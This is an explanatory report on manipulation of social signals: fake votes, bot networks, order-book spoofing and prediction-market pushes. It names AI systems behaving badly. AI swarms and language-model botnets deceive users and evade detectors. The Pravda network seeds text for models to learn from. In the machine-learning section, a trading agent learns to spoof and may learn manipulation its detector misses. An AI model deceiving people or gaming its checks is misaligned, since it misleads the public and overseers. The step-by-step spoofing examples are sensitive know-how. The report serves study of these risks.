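The difference between upvotes and downvotes is a problem for Poojary and Berry's premise. If users suspected that some upvotes were fake, they should have discounted upvotes and taken downvotes more seriously, but they did the opposite. This may have had little to do with evidence, though. Speaking to MIT News, Duncan Watts, then studying social influence at Microsoft Research, described the corrections as "friends" stepping in and asked whether the site simply had a positive culture.

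A later experiment suggests the pattern isn't universal. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, wrote a program that picked new Reddit posts and comments, randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked the score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, a fake upvote raised the final score by 11 percent on average and a fake downvote lowered it by 5 percent. Across 96,486 comments, a fake downvote lowered the score by 37 percent, with no sign of the corrections that Muchnik and colleagues had seen. Fake upvotes didn't significantly raise comments' average score, although some tests less sensitive to a few hugely popular comments did find an increase.

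Reddit's ranking may explain part of the difference. Reddit shows high-scoring items first, whereas Glenski and Weninger describe the earlier site's ranking as based only on time. A downvoted comment on Reddit moves down the page, so fewer people see it and can correct the vote. The vote therefore distorts the ranking and also misleads readers, much as a fake rating does on a shopping site.

Both experiments provide strong causal evidence, but only about very small injections. They also can't show that anyone learned something false, because a comment has no correct score.

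### Networks of inauthentic accounts

A campaign may use thousands of accounts, and researchers can't ethically run one on the public, so they use simulations. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) simulated a platform where each user either posts something new or reshares an item from a feed of limited length. Users prefer high-quality items but can judge them only by their appeal. Posts from fake accounts have zero quality, and in some runs they have more appeal than honest posts.

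The average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once each person followed about 1 percent of the fake accounts (for example, ten out of 1,000). Beyond that point, making the fake posts more appealing made little difference, since they already filled people's feeds. In this case, injected content acts partly as denial of service because it crowds out honest posts.

Getting popular users to follow the fakes was slightly more harmful than getting random users to follow them, but only below the 1 percent mark. Above it, targeting popular users did less damage, because their feeds soon filled with junk while ordinary users' feeds stayed cleaner. This is compatible with the importance of centrality in the work of Ntemos and colleagues, because the adversaries there are themselves central and everyone keeps listening to them. Here they only have influential followers, who can reshare a limited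 amount.

In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues later ran similar simulations on a network taken from real data and found that the presence of influential accounts makes communities more vulnerable. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a network with hubs can be easier to manipulate even if targeting the hubs isn't the best tactic.

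Low-quality articles on Facebook and Twitter had been about as likely to go viral as better ones. Lou and colleagues' model reproduced this pattern with fake accounts but not without them. (The group had earlier explained the pattern by information overload alone, but retracted that paper after finding an error.) The model's result shows that fake accounts could produce the pattern, but it is weak evidence that they did, because false stories may also spread by being more surprising.

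The best-known real campaign seems to have achieved much less than the simulated ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is consistent with both models, in which accounts that few people listen to have little influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so changing votes may be the wrong test of its success.

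*X under Musk's leadership* (2025) found no significant change in coordinated inauthentic activity on X (formerly Twitter), and an increase in the number of active accounts that looked like bots.

### Accounts run by AI

Older influence campaigns were expensive to staff, and they often repeated themselves, which made them easier to spot. Schroeder and colleagues describe a newer threat, the AI swarm, which is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in different voices, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. A swarm could make one adversary's opinion look like the independent agreement of many people, because users tend to count each account as separate evidence. Honest users would also find it very hard to estimate what share of accounts are fake.

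Researchers have already documented botnets powered by language models on real platforms, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates crisis discussions on the messaging service Telegram. *TeleTwin* also cites an experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated botnet powered by language models. Detectors often look for accounts that post the same content at nearly the same time, and a language model can easily vary both the content and the timing.

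Looser tests for coordination would also catch honest people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) observes that memes, hashtags and viral trends lead many people to act alike at the same time without anyone directing them. It also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even when no human directly controls them. Investigators who find a coordinated group therefore still have to work out whether anyone organised it.

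AI systems can also be misled. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove that agents that read text with language models and learn in sequence from one another's decisions will form an information cascade. This follows partly from the design, in which each agent combines a language model with a separate component that applies Bayes' rule. But they also show herding in numerical experiments on identifying hate speech and judging product quality. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them.

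It is much less clear how much AI-run accounts change people's minds on real platforms. Schroeder and colleagues note that text from language models has shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, but platform users can scroll past text that laboratory participants have to read. *IO Factory* (2026) measures influence by running matched simulations with and without the campaign's accounts and comparing how far the population's opinions move towards the campaign's goal. This is a sensible method, but the result depends on how faithfully the simulated civilians imitate people, and the same comparison can't be made on a real platform because nobody can rerun the same period without the fake accounts.

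## Market manipulation: false orders and the prices others learn from

In a financial market, people learn from what others are willing to pay. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a trader who has studied the company thinks it is worth $104. The trader buys, which pushes the price up a little, and others can learn from the rise without knowing who caused it or why. After many such trades, the price reflects research that no single trader has seen in full.

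Traders can also learn from offers that nobody has accepted yet. Exchanges collect these in a limit order book, which *From informal markets to Limit Order Book dynamics* (2025) calls the most common infrastructure for markets with publicly visible orders. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. It stays in the book until someone takes it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades at once, taking the best prices on the other side first. If many more people are waiting to buy than to sell, the price may be about to rise, and many traders act on that.

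A limit order is more credible than a review in one respect, because someone may accept it, and then the trader who placed it has to pay. But this matters little if the trader can cancel the order before anyone accepts it.

### Trades, orders and claims

A manipulator can mislead others with claims, trades or orders. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) distinguishes spreading false information from manipulating through the trading process itself. In a "pump and dump", someone makes claims to talk up a share they already own and then sells it. False posts can now mislead trading programs as well as people. Manipulators who use trades may secretly buy from themselves to make a share look popular, or buy from others to move a price on which another bet depends. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing.

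Insider trading differs from market manipulation because it moves the price towards what the share is worth, so people who learn from the price get more accurate information. Suppose an executive knows that their company will soon receive a takeover offer of $120 a share, and buys shares at $100. The purchase is unfair to whoever sells, and usually illegal, but it pushes the price towards $120.

Honest trading can also mislead people. If a pension fund sells a large holding because it needs cash, the price may fall and others may wrongly suspect bad news. A definition of manipulation based only on effects would include this sale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, quoted in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), requires intentional or wilful conduct. US law also defines spoofing by intent, as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel"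 before the trade happens.

Intent is hard to establish from the orders alone. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found that traders cancel 95 percent of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the median order lasts less than a second. Most of these cancellations are legitimate. For example, a trader who offers to buy at $100 has good reason to withdraw the offer when bad news arrives.

### A false order, step by step

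The order book below is adapted from an illustration by Wang and colleagues. One of its orders is false.

| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $101.12 | 4 |
| | $101.10 | 15 |
| | $101.04 | 20 |
| | $101.03 | 8 |
| Offers to buy | $101.01 | 3 |
| | $101.00 | 200 (false) |
| | $100.99 | 11 |
| | $100.98 | 18 |

Suppose the spoofer owns ten shares and wants to sell them. Without the false order, the spoofer would get $101.01 for three shares and $100.99 for the other seven, or $1,009.96 in total.

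Instead, the spoofer first offers to buy 200 shares at $101.00, one cent below the best genuine offer. Sellers will trade with the buyer at $101.01 first, which gives the false order some protection. Offers to buy now make up 83 percent of the shares in the book, up from 41 percent, so traders who read the book expect the price to rise. Suppose they buy the eight shares on sale at $101.03, and one of them offers to buy ten more at the same price. The spoofer sells ten shares to that trader for $1,010.30 and cancels the order for 200. The best remaining offer for the trader's ten new shares is $101.01.

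The spoofer has gained 34 cents, so spoofing has to be large or frequent to be worthwhile. It can be fast. In a British regulator's example of alleged spoofing, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, a trader used false sell orders to buy cheaply, then false buy orders to sell at a higher price, all within 0.6 seconds. The sums can also be large. JP Morgan paid about $920 million in 2020 to settle spoofing allegations.

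The spoofer's main risk is that someone accepts the false order. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) shows how this risk affects profit with an example in which the spoofer wants to buy two shares. One share is on sale at 10 and the next at 11, so buying both now costs 21. If the spoofer waits, all prices will move up or down by one. When both moves are equally likely, buying later also costs 21 on average.

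Suppose a false offer to sell reduces the chance of a rise from one half to $p$, and someone accepts that offer with probability $q$. The spoofer then has to buy a third share to replace the one sold, at a net loss of 1. The expected cost is

$$C = 19(1-p)+23p+q = 19+4p+q.$$

If the false order reduces $p$ to 0.35, the cost is 20.4 + $q$, and spoofing is profitable if the chance that another trader accepts the order is below 60 percent. If it reduces $p$ only to 0.45, that chance must be below 20 percent. Spoofers therefore tend to place false orders slightly away from the best price, where other traders still notice them but are less likely to accept them.

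The order must also be large enough to change what others believe. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020) found that a spoofer in a simulated market could profit by showing false orders that outnumbered the orders already in the book.

### Traders who learn from the book

Researchers can measure the harm more easily in a simulated market, where they know which orders are false and can run the same day with and without them. Wang and Wellman (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a market with 28 or 65 traders and a single asset whose value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader occasionally gets a noisy observation of that value. Some traders set their prices using only their own observations and a random margin, while others also learn from the order book.

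A book-reader who wants to buy estimates the chance that an offer at price $P$ will succeed as

$$f(P)=\frac{A_{\le P}}{A_{\le P}+R_{\ge P}}.$$

Here $A_{\le P}$ counts recent evidence that a price of $P$ is enough, meaning offers to sell, and accepted offers to buy, at $P$ or less. $R_{\ge P}$ counts offers to buy at $P$ or more that nobody accepted. A reader who values the asset at $v$ chooses the price that maximises $(v-P)f(P)$.

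For example, suppose a buyer who reads the order book values the asset at 110 and is choosing between offering 100 and 104. At 100, six past offers count towards success and four towards failure, so the estimated chance of success is 60 percent and the expected gain is 10 × 0.6 = 6. At 104, the counts are nine and one, so the expected gain is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The buyer therefore offers 100. If a spoofer then adds ten offers to buy at 102, which nobody accepts, the estimated chance of success at 100 falls to 6/20, or 30 percent, and the expected gain falls to 3. The estimate for 104 doesn't change, so the buyer offers 104 instead. Sellers who read the book are also misled and hold out for more, because many people appear willing to pay 102.

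In the simulation, the spoofer kept an offer to buy 200 units just below the best genuine one and replaced it whenever the best offer changed. For each mix of traders, Wang and Wellman compared 20,000 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the spoofer was present. Spoofing raised prices in every setting that had book-readers, and it raised them more with 28 traders than with 65.

The error tended to grow when most traders read the order book, because those who had raised their offers seemed to confirm one another's mistake, much as in an information cascade. When most traders ignored the book, their orders partly corrected the error of those who read it. The effect also tended to fade as traders gathered more observations of their own, although prices in real markets may not correct so readily.

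Wang and colleagues report that in a market with 28 traders, book-readers as a group lost an average of 184 to spoofing, while traders who ignored the book gained 19. With 65 traders, the readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net loss was less than 1 percent of all traders' combined gains from trading, which were about 18,000 in the smaller market and 43,000 in the larger one.

The spoofer gained very little. In a separate test, a trader who bought one unit cheaply and sold it later made about 4 more by spoofing in between. We can't compare this gain directly with the readers' losses, because those come from runs with much longer spoofing. The model also assumes the spoofer reacts instantly, so nobody accepts a false order.

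A second simulation found much larger losses. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated 1,160 market days with 500 traders who price at random around their own valuation, 500 who buy when the price is below their valuation and sell when it is above, and ten fast traders who predict prices from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit. The distance between the false orders and the best price made no difference within the range Byrd tested.

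On average, nine of the ten readers lost about $268,000 each per day. The tenth, with the fastest connection to the exchange, lost about $15,000. The spoofer made $89,000, less than 4 percent of what the readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. They probably gained mainly by selling to the slower readers at inflated prices. Byrd suggests that they gained because the readers could no longer exploit them, but the nine slower readers were already losing slightly when Byrd put an honest agent in the spoofer's place.

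The dollar amounts shouldn't be taken literally, since real firms losing this much would presumably stop trading on the book. But in both simulations, spoofing hurts traders who learn from others and helps those who don't. The results also suggest that the spoofer's profit is a poor measure of the damage.

### The cost of ignoring the book

A trader can avoid being misled by false orders by ignoring the order book, but the market's prices then reflect less of what traders collectively know. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues looked for stable outcomes, in which no trader could gain by switching to another available strategy. The table shows the traders' total gains in three of the 28-trader markets, with the share who read the book in brackets.

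| Market | No spoofing | Spoofing | No book-reading allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, fair private information | 18,189 (100%) | 18,040 (91%) | 16,914 |
| Stable value, very poor private information | 18,265 (100%) | 18,125 (87%) | 18,213 |
| Volatile value, very poor private information | 18,253 (87%) | 17,999 (97%) | 17,861 |

In the first market, spoofing costs the traders less than 1 percent of their gains, while losing access to the order book costs them 7 percent, so they would do much better to tolerate the spoofer. The advantage is smaller in the third market and negligible in the second. But in two of the 65-trader markets where private information was very poor, traders as a group did better when nobody could read the book.

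Spoofing can also stop traders from reading the order book. In another 28-trader market, with moderate volatility and good private information, 58 percent of traders read the book in one stable outcome without spoofing, and total gains were 17,947, though the market could also settle into an outcome with no readers. With a spoofer, the only stable outcome that Wang and colleagues found had no readers and total gains of 16,774. Most of the harm in this case comes from lost trust, whereas mistrust of Amazon reviews slightly helped shoppers by forcing sellers to cut prices.

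In most markets, however, some traders kept reading the order book because doing so was still profitable. This improves prices but leaves the spoofer with traders to mislead.

Traders can also ignore only the part of the order book where false orders are likely to be. Spoofers prefer to place these orders just behind the best price, and when traders ignored the second-best price on each side, the price distortion almost disappeared. In tests without spoofing, traders who ignored the second-best price earned 655 on average, the same as those who used the whole book, while those who ignored the best price earned 645. A spoofer can respond by moving the false orders further from the best price, but they then have less effect.

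An exchange can do something similar for everyone by hiding the best few prices. Hiding one or two levels on each side increased traders' total gains in the two less volatile markets that Wang and colleagues tested. In the most volatile market it did more harm than good, because the information was out of date by the time traders saw it. Real exchanges have also tried changing what they publish. Tao and colleagues report that in 2002, to deter spoofing, the Korea Exchange stopped publishing the total volume of orders on each side, while showing the volumes at ten price levels instead of five.

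### Programs that learn to manipulate

A trading program can learn to spoof without being programmed to. Byrd replaced the hand-written spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It could sell, buy at the current price, offer to buy slightly below that price, cancel or refresh its orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit from each completed position, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

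After ten simulated days of practice, the program had learned to buy shares, place large buy orders, wait for the traders who read the order book to push up the price, then sell its shares and cancel the orders. Each of these actions is legal on its own. With its most profitable order size, the program made about $121,000 a day, more than the hand-written spoofer did.

To train the program away from this, Byrd first built a detector. It takes an agent's last 20 order actions and gives a score θ from 0 to 1 for how much they look like spoofing. Byrd then tried two ways of using it. One multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by 1 − θ, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as only $200. The other left the reward alone but made suspicious actions less likely. Where $Q_a$ is the long-run reward that the program expects from action $a$, and $\theta_a$ is the score its history would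 have after that action, it chose actions with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q_a(1-\theta_a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b(1-\theta_b)}}.$$

The table compares these programs with an honest fixed rule and with a learning program that couldn't cancel orders.

| Trading agent | Daily profit | Average spoofing score | Average daily loss of each slower book-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
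| Learner that can't cancel | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learner rewarded only for profit | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents profit without learning to spoof, but the last column makes this doubtful. Training cut the readers' losses by almost 90 percent, but they still lost about 50 times as much as they did with the honest rule. Some of the agents' extra profit may be legitimate, since they had more actions available than the honest rule used. They may also have learned a milder form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

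In testing, the detector had 36 false alarms and one miss among roughly 520,000 sequences, but Byrd trained and tested it on simulated spoofers of the same design. A regulator would also need to know which orders came from the same trader, and public market data don't show this.

According to Tao and colleagues, the traders modelled by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues always manipulate the market when they want their investments to grow as fast as possible, unless extra costs or fines make it unprofitable. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that any learning algorithm can come to manipulate the order book unintentionally, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this. Gu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to find a spoofing strategy that was more profitable and more harmful than Wang and Wellman's. Their result shows how effective learned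 spoofing can be, but because they set out to find a spoofing strategy, it doesn't show that programs discover spoofing unprompted.

Algorithms that learn to spoof create a problem for laws based on intent. Byrd notes that US regulators don't treat merely reckless trading as spoofing, so a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the law, even though the traders it misled would lose as much as if the firm had intended it.

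### The Jane Street case

Manipulation by trades can be harder to identify because the manipulator actually buys and sells. The current dispute over Jane Street, an American trading firm, is an example. On 3 July 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, which accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. The firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025).

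Traders can bet on the index with options, whose final payout depends on the index level on the day they expire. Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025) reports that SEBI alleged the group distorted the index on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 to benefit very large options positions. According to SteelEye's summary of the order, *Jain Street Fine*, SEBI alleged that on 17 January 2024 the group aggressively bought the bank shares and related futures from the opening until shortly before noon, and became the largest net buyer in the market.

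Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares, which raises the index by 0.5 percent. Other traders take the rise as good news, so the firm can cheaply place $700 million of bets that the index will fall. It then sells the shares, and the index drops back. The firm loses about $0.5 million on the shares but gains $3.5 million on the bets. These numbers are invented, and in practice the prices of options don't move exactly in line with the index. The people on the other side of the bets learned from a price that the firm had moved to mislead them.

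SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees (then about $570 million), which it said the firm had gained unlawfully. Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that SEBI lifted the ban two weeks later, after the firm deposited the money in escrow. As of October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

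Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to staff, quoted by Business Standard, it called its trading "basic index arbitrage" and said that SEBI misunderstood standard hedging practices. It also appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's documents. In September 2026 it told the tribunal that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026).

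At a hearing on 5 October, Jane Street's lawyer argued that shares in the index had risen while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The next day, SEBI's lawyer replied that the firm already had over 10 gigabytes of data and should explain its trades instead of asking for more. He added that SEBI would probably withdraw the order if the firm could show it hadn't manipulated the market.

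The tribunal ruled on 9 December that SEBI must hand over missing records of Jane Street's trades, along with anonymised details of the orders on the other side, according to Joshi in *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs with four Jane Street entities*. SEBI can withhold its internal deliberations and surveillance alerts. The ruling was only about documents, so whether Jane Street manipulated the index remains undecided.

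### Manipulation or arbitrage

Index arbitrage means profiting from a gap between two prices for the same thing. Suppose the shares in an index cost 50,000 in total, while options let a trader sell the same index for 50,100. An arbitrageur buys the shares, sells the index through options, and makes 100 whether the index rises or falls. These trades also help other traders by bringing the two prices closer together.

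An arbitrageur and a manipulator might therefore both buy shares while betting against the index. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the combined trade would still be worth making if the firm's own trading didn't move prices. An arbitrageur would still make the 100, because the gap was already there. The manipulator in the invented example above would have no reason to expect a profit.

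The relative size of the two positions is useful evidence of manipulation. If the firm in that example had bet only $100 million against the index, its gain on the bets would have roughly cancelled its loss on the shares. A much larger bet gives the firm a reason to move the index. But a mismatch doesn't prove it did so, since a firm may honestly expect the index to fall and use shares to offset only part of its risk.

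How the firm buys is also informative. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues point out that honest traders usually try not to move the price because doing so makes their trades more expensive, while a manipulator profits from moving it. A firm that repeatedly paid more than it needed to for shares would look suspicious, but an arbitrageur may also buy aggressively to get the shares before the gap closes.

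Jane Street's argument that shares rose while it was selling is weaker than it sounds. If other people were buying heavily, the shares could have risen despite the firm's sales, and might have risen further without those sales. A rise while the firm was buying also wouldn't prove that the firm caused it. Wang and Wellman could run the same market again without the spoofer, but SEBI has to estimate what would have happened without Jane Street's trades. Records of other traders' orders should help with that estimate, and prices from just before each purchase could show whether there was a gap for an arbitrageur to exploit.

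## Whether a manipulated price corrects itself

When somebody pushes a price away from an asset's value, anyone who knows that value can profit by trading the other way. Many economists have therefore argued that markets undo manipulation by themselves. Prediction markets are good for testing this because the outcome each contract depends on eventually becomes known. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62 percent.

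### The argument for self-correction

Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and a manipulator buys contracts that pay $1 if it happens until the price reaches 60 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can sell contracts for 60 cents that are worth 50 cents on average. If enough traders notice the error and have money to bet, they will sell until the price is back at 50 cents. The price may become more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator, because traders who expect to win money from manipulators have more reason to study the event.

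*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) works out this last step by adapting a standard model by Kyle, in which an informed trader hides among people who trade for unrelated reasons. The informed trader's expected profit is $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, where $\sigma_v$ measures the uncertainty about the asset's value and $\sigma_u$ the typical size of the uninformed orders. The price reveals half of what the informed trader knows, measured by variance. Doubling the uninformed orders doubles the profit but doesn't change the price's accuracy, because the informed trader also trades twice as much. But if the larger profit attracts a second trader with the same information, the price reveals two-thirds of what they know.

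Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average doesn't affect prices. The unpredictable part of the target has the same effect as extra uninformed orders, which can attract more informed traders.

The claim that manipulators make prices more accurate is about averages. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator who buys more than others expected raises the price on that occasion. Someone who relies on one price on one day may therefore still be misled.

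The model also assumes that traders don't mind risk, have unlimited budgets and pay no trading costs. It includes only one manipulator, who is rational, and assumes that everyone knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. Hanson and Oprea themselves say, in a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, that one can reasonably question whether models with such assumptions apply to real markets.

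### Money, caution and doubt

Limited money and a dislike of risk are enough to stop a price from fully correcting. Suppose the other traders all know that the true chance is $\pi$, have total wealth $W$, and bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common model of caution. If the manipulator spends $M$ on contracts and holds them, the price settles at

$$P=\frac{M+\pi W}{M+W}.$$

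When $\pi$ is 50 percent and the other traders have $9 for every $1 of the manipulator's, the price stays at 55 cents, even though the other traders all know it is too high. They could push it lower only by betting more than they think prudent, since they lose their stakes half the time. New traders can bring the price closer to 50 cents, but only if they hear about the opportunity and can get money into the market.

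*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated traders. A large trader with a mistaken valuation moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The effect faded, but lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

Smart and colleagues also point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms with strict betting limits, such as $3,500 per market on PredictIt. In 2024 a newer platform, Kalshi, announced that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. Removing the limits helps people correct prices as well as distort them, so the overall effect isn't obvious, but we can learn little from the older evidence about very rich manipulators.

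Traders also have to decide whether the price is wrong. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, another large platform, and temporarily raised his odds. Other traders couldn't be sure whether the bettor was trying to mislead them or knew something they didn't. Trump won, so the bettor may have been right. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50 percent chance, sees a price of 60 cents, and gives the price and their own opinion equal weight. Their estimate rises to 55 percent, which halves the profit they expect from selling, and if all traders trusted the price completely, none would have a reason to correct it.

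Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* describes markets in which some traders tried to manipulate prices to influence outsiders who were using those prices to forecast values. It reports no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate. However, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was manipulation could stop a market from producing informative prices and mislead the forecasters. The size of the manipulators' budgets may explain at least part of the difference.

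### An experiment in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the first large field experiment on this question. They used Manifold, a platform with about 10,000 active users whose play money could at the time be turned into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell by 5 points, and made no trades in the third. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

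The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. The markets corrected only part of it. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, or 56 percent of its original size. Among the 771 markets whose questions were still open after 60 days, 59 percent of the gap remained. The 60-day estimate of 5.6 points is imprecise, but its 95 percent confidence interval, about 3 to 8 points, excludes zero.

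Most of the correction came early, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's own model of cautious traders. The closer a price gets to its old level, the less traders can gain by moving it further.

Some markets were harder to move than others. The table shows how much of the push remained after one week. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect.

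| Characteristic | Remaining in markets with it | Remaining in other markets | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 53% | 77% | 0.096 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% | 0.041 |
| Above-median total volume | 69% | 81% | 0.191 |
| Above-median number of comments | 69% | 84% | 0.071 |
| Above-median number of traders | 67% | 83% | 0.056 |

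All five differences are in the direction we would expect if manipulated prices correct themselves. An outside forecast, for instance, gives traders a reason to doubt a price that has suddenly moved. But only one of the differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these characteristics at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

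The stakes were also tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move, which was worth $2 to a charity. A trader who fully reversed one of these price changes could expect to gain about ten cents. The small stakes may have discouraged traders from correcting prices, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and the two groups' average prices still differed on each of the six days for which they had full data. Prices seemed to correct faster than in the play-money markets, but the sample was too small to be sure.

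In an older experiment, which Camerer reported in 1998, the effect of large racetrack bets seemed to vanish much sooner, within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left their money in the market, so other traders had to bet against it to restore the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi's results are strong evidence against quick and complete correction in small markets, but much weaker evidence about markets where millions of dollars are at stake. Traders in those larger markets can earn more by correcting a price but also need more money to do it, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last even longer there.

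### Correction that comes too late

A manipulated price can correct itself within seconds and still do harm if someone has already used it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin rises over five minutes. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the deadline, raise its price briefly and collect the payout.

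After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds before each deadline. When the contract was still close to even odds, about a quarter of the resulting price move reversed in the ten seconds after the deadline, when the contract had already settled. Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. A side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning shortly before the deadline normally lost 1 percent of the time, but it lost 34 percent of the time when a last-second push ran against it.

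Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts were identified by their profits, and their owners' intent couldn't be observed, so some may belong to people who were lucky.

In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push during the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because Dai and colleagues had picked accounts that did well earlier. After the change, late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than usual, which is better evidence of its effect.

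### When a false price becomes true

A manipulated price may never correct itself if people act on it in a way that makes it accurate. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a company that is considering a project and looks to its share price for information. Suppose the project is equally likely to gain $120 million or lose $100 million. On average it is worth $10 million, so without further information the company should go ahead. A speculator has an even chance of knowing which outcome will occur, and otherwise knows nothing.

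A speculator with bad news sells. If one without any news behaves in the same way, selling means bad news one time in three, and the project's expected value after a sale is

$$\tfrac13(-100)+\tfrac23(10)\approx -27$$

million dollars. The company therefore cancels, even though it knows that the seller may be bluffing.

The uninformed speculator can profit from this by selling borrowed shares in two stages. Two-thirds of the time, the market detects the first sale, the price falls at once and the speculator earns nothing. Otherwise, somebody else's purchase hides the sale, and the speculator gets a good price. A second sale may then lead the company to cancel the project, which lets the speculator replace the first batch of borrowed shares cheaply. When the speculator is uninformed, this selling costs the company two-ninths of the project's average value, or about $2.2 million in this example.

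Once the company has cancelled the project, its shares are worth less, so a trader who knows the project was good can't use that knowledge to profit by buying them. Without that profit, the price doesn't correct itself. The same manipulation doesn't work with purchases, because a speculator who buys shares and misleads the company into a bad project lowers the value of their own shares.

The company has some protection, because it would ignore its share price if that were more profitable on average. Goldstein and Guembel also suggest that it could commit to going ahead with an investment after moderate selling and cancel only after heavy selling. Their paper cites evidence that managers learn from share prices, but its result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often speculators exploit this.

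### Election odds as news

Elections could have a similar feedback loop. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that election odds could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a candidate who seems to be losing momentum may do worse as a result (*Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026). By the US midterms of November 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi had partnerships with major news organisations, and many voters saw the odds without visiting a market.

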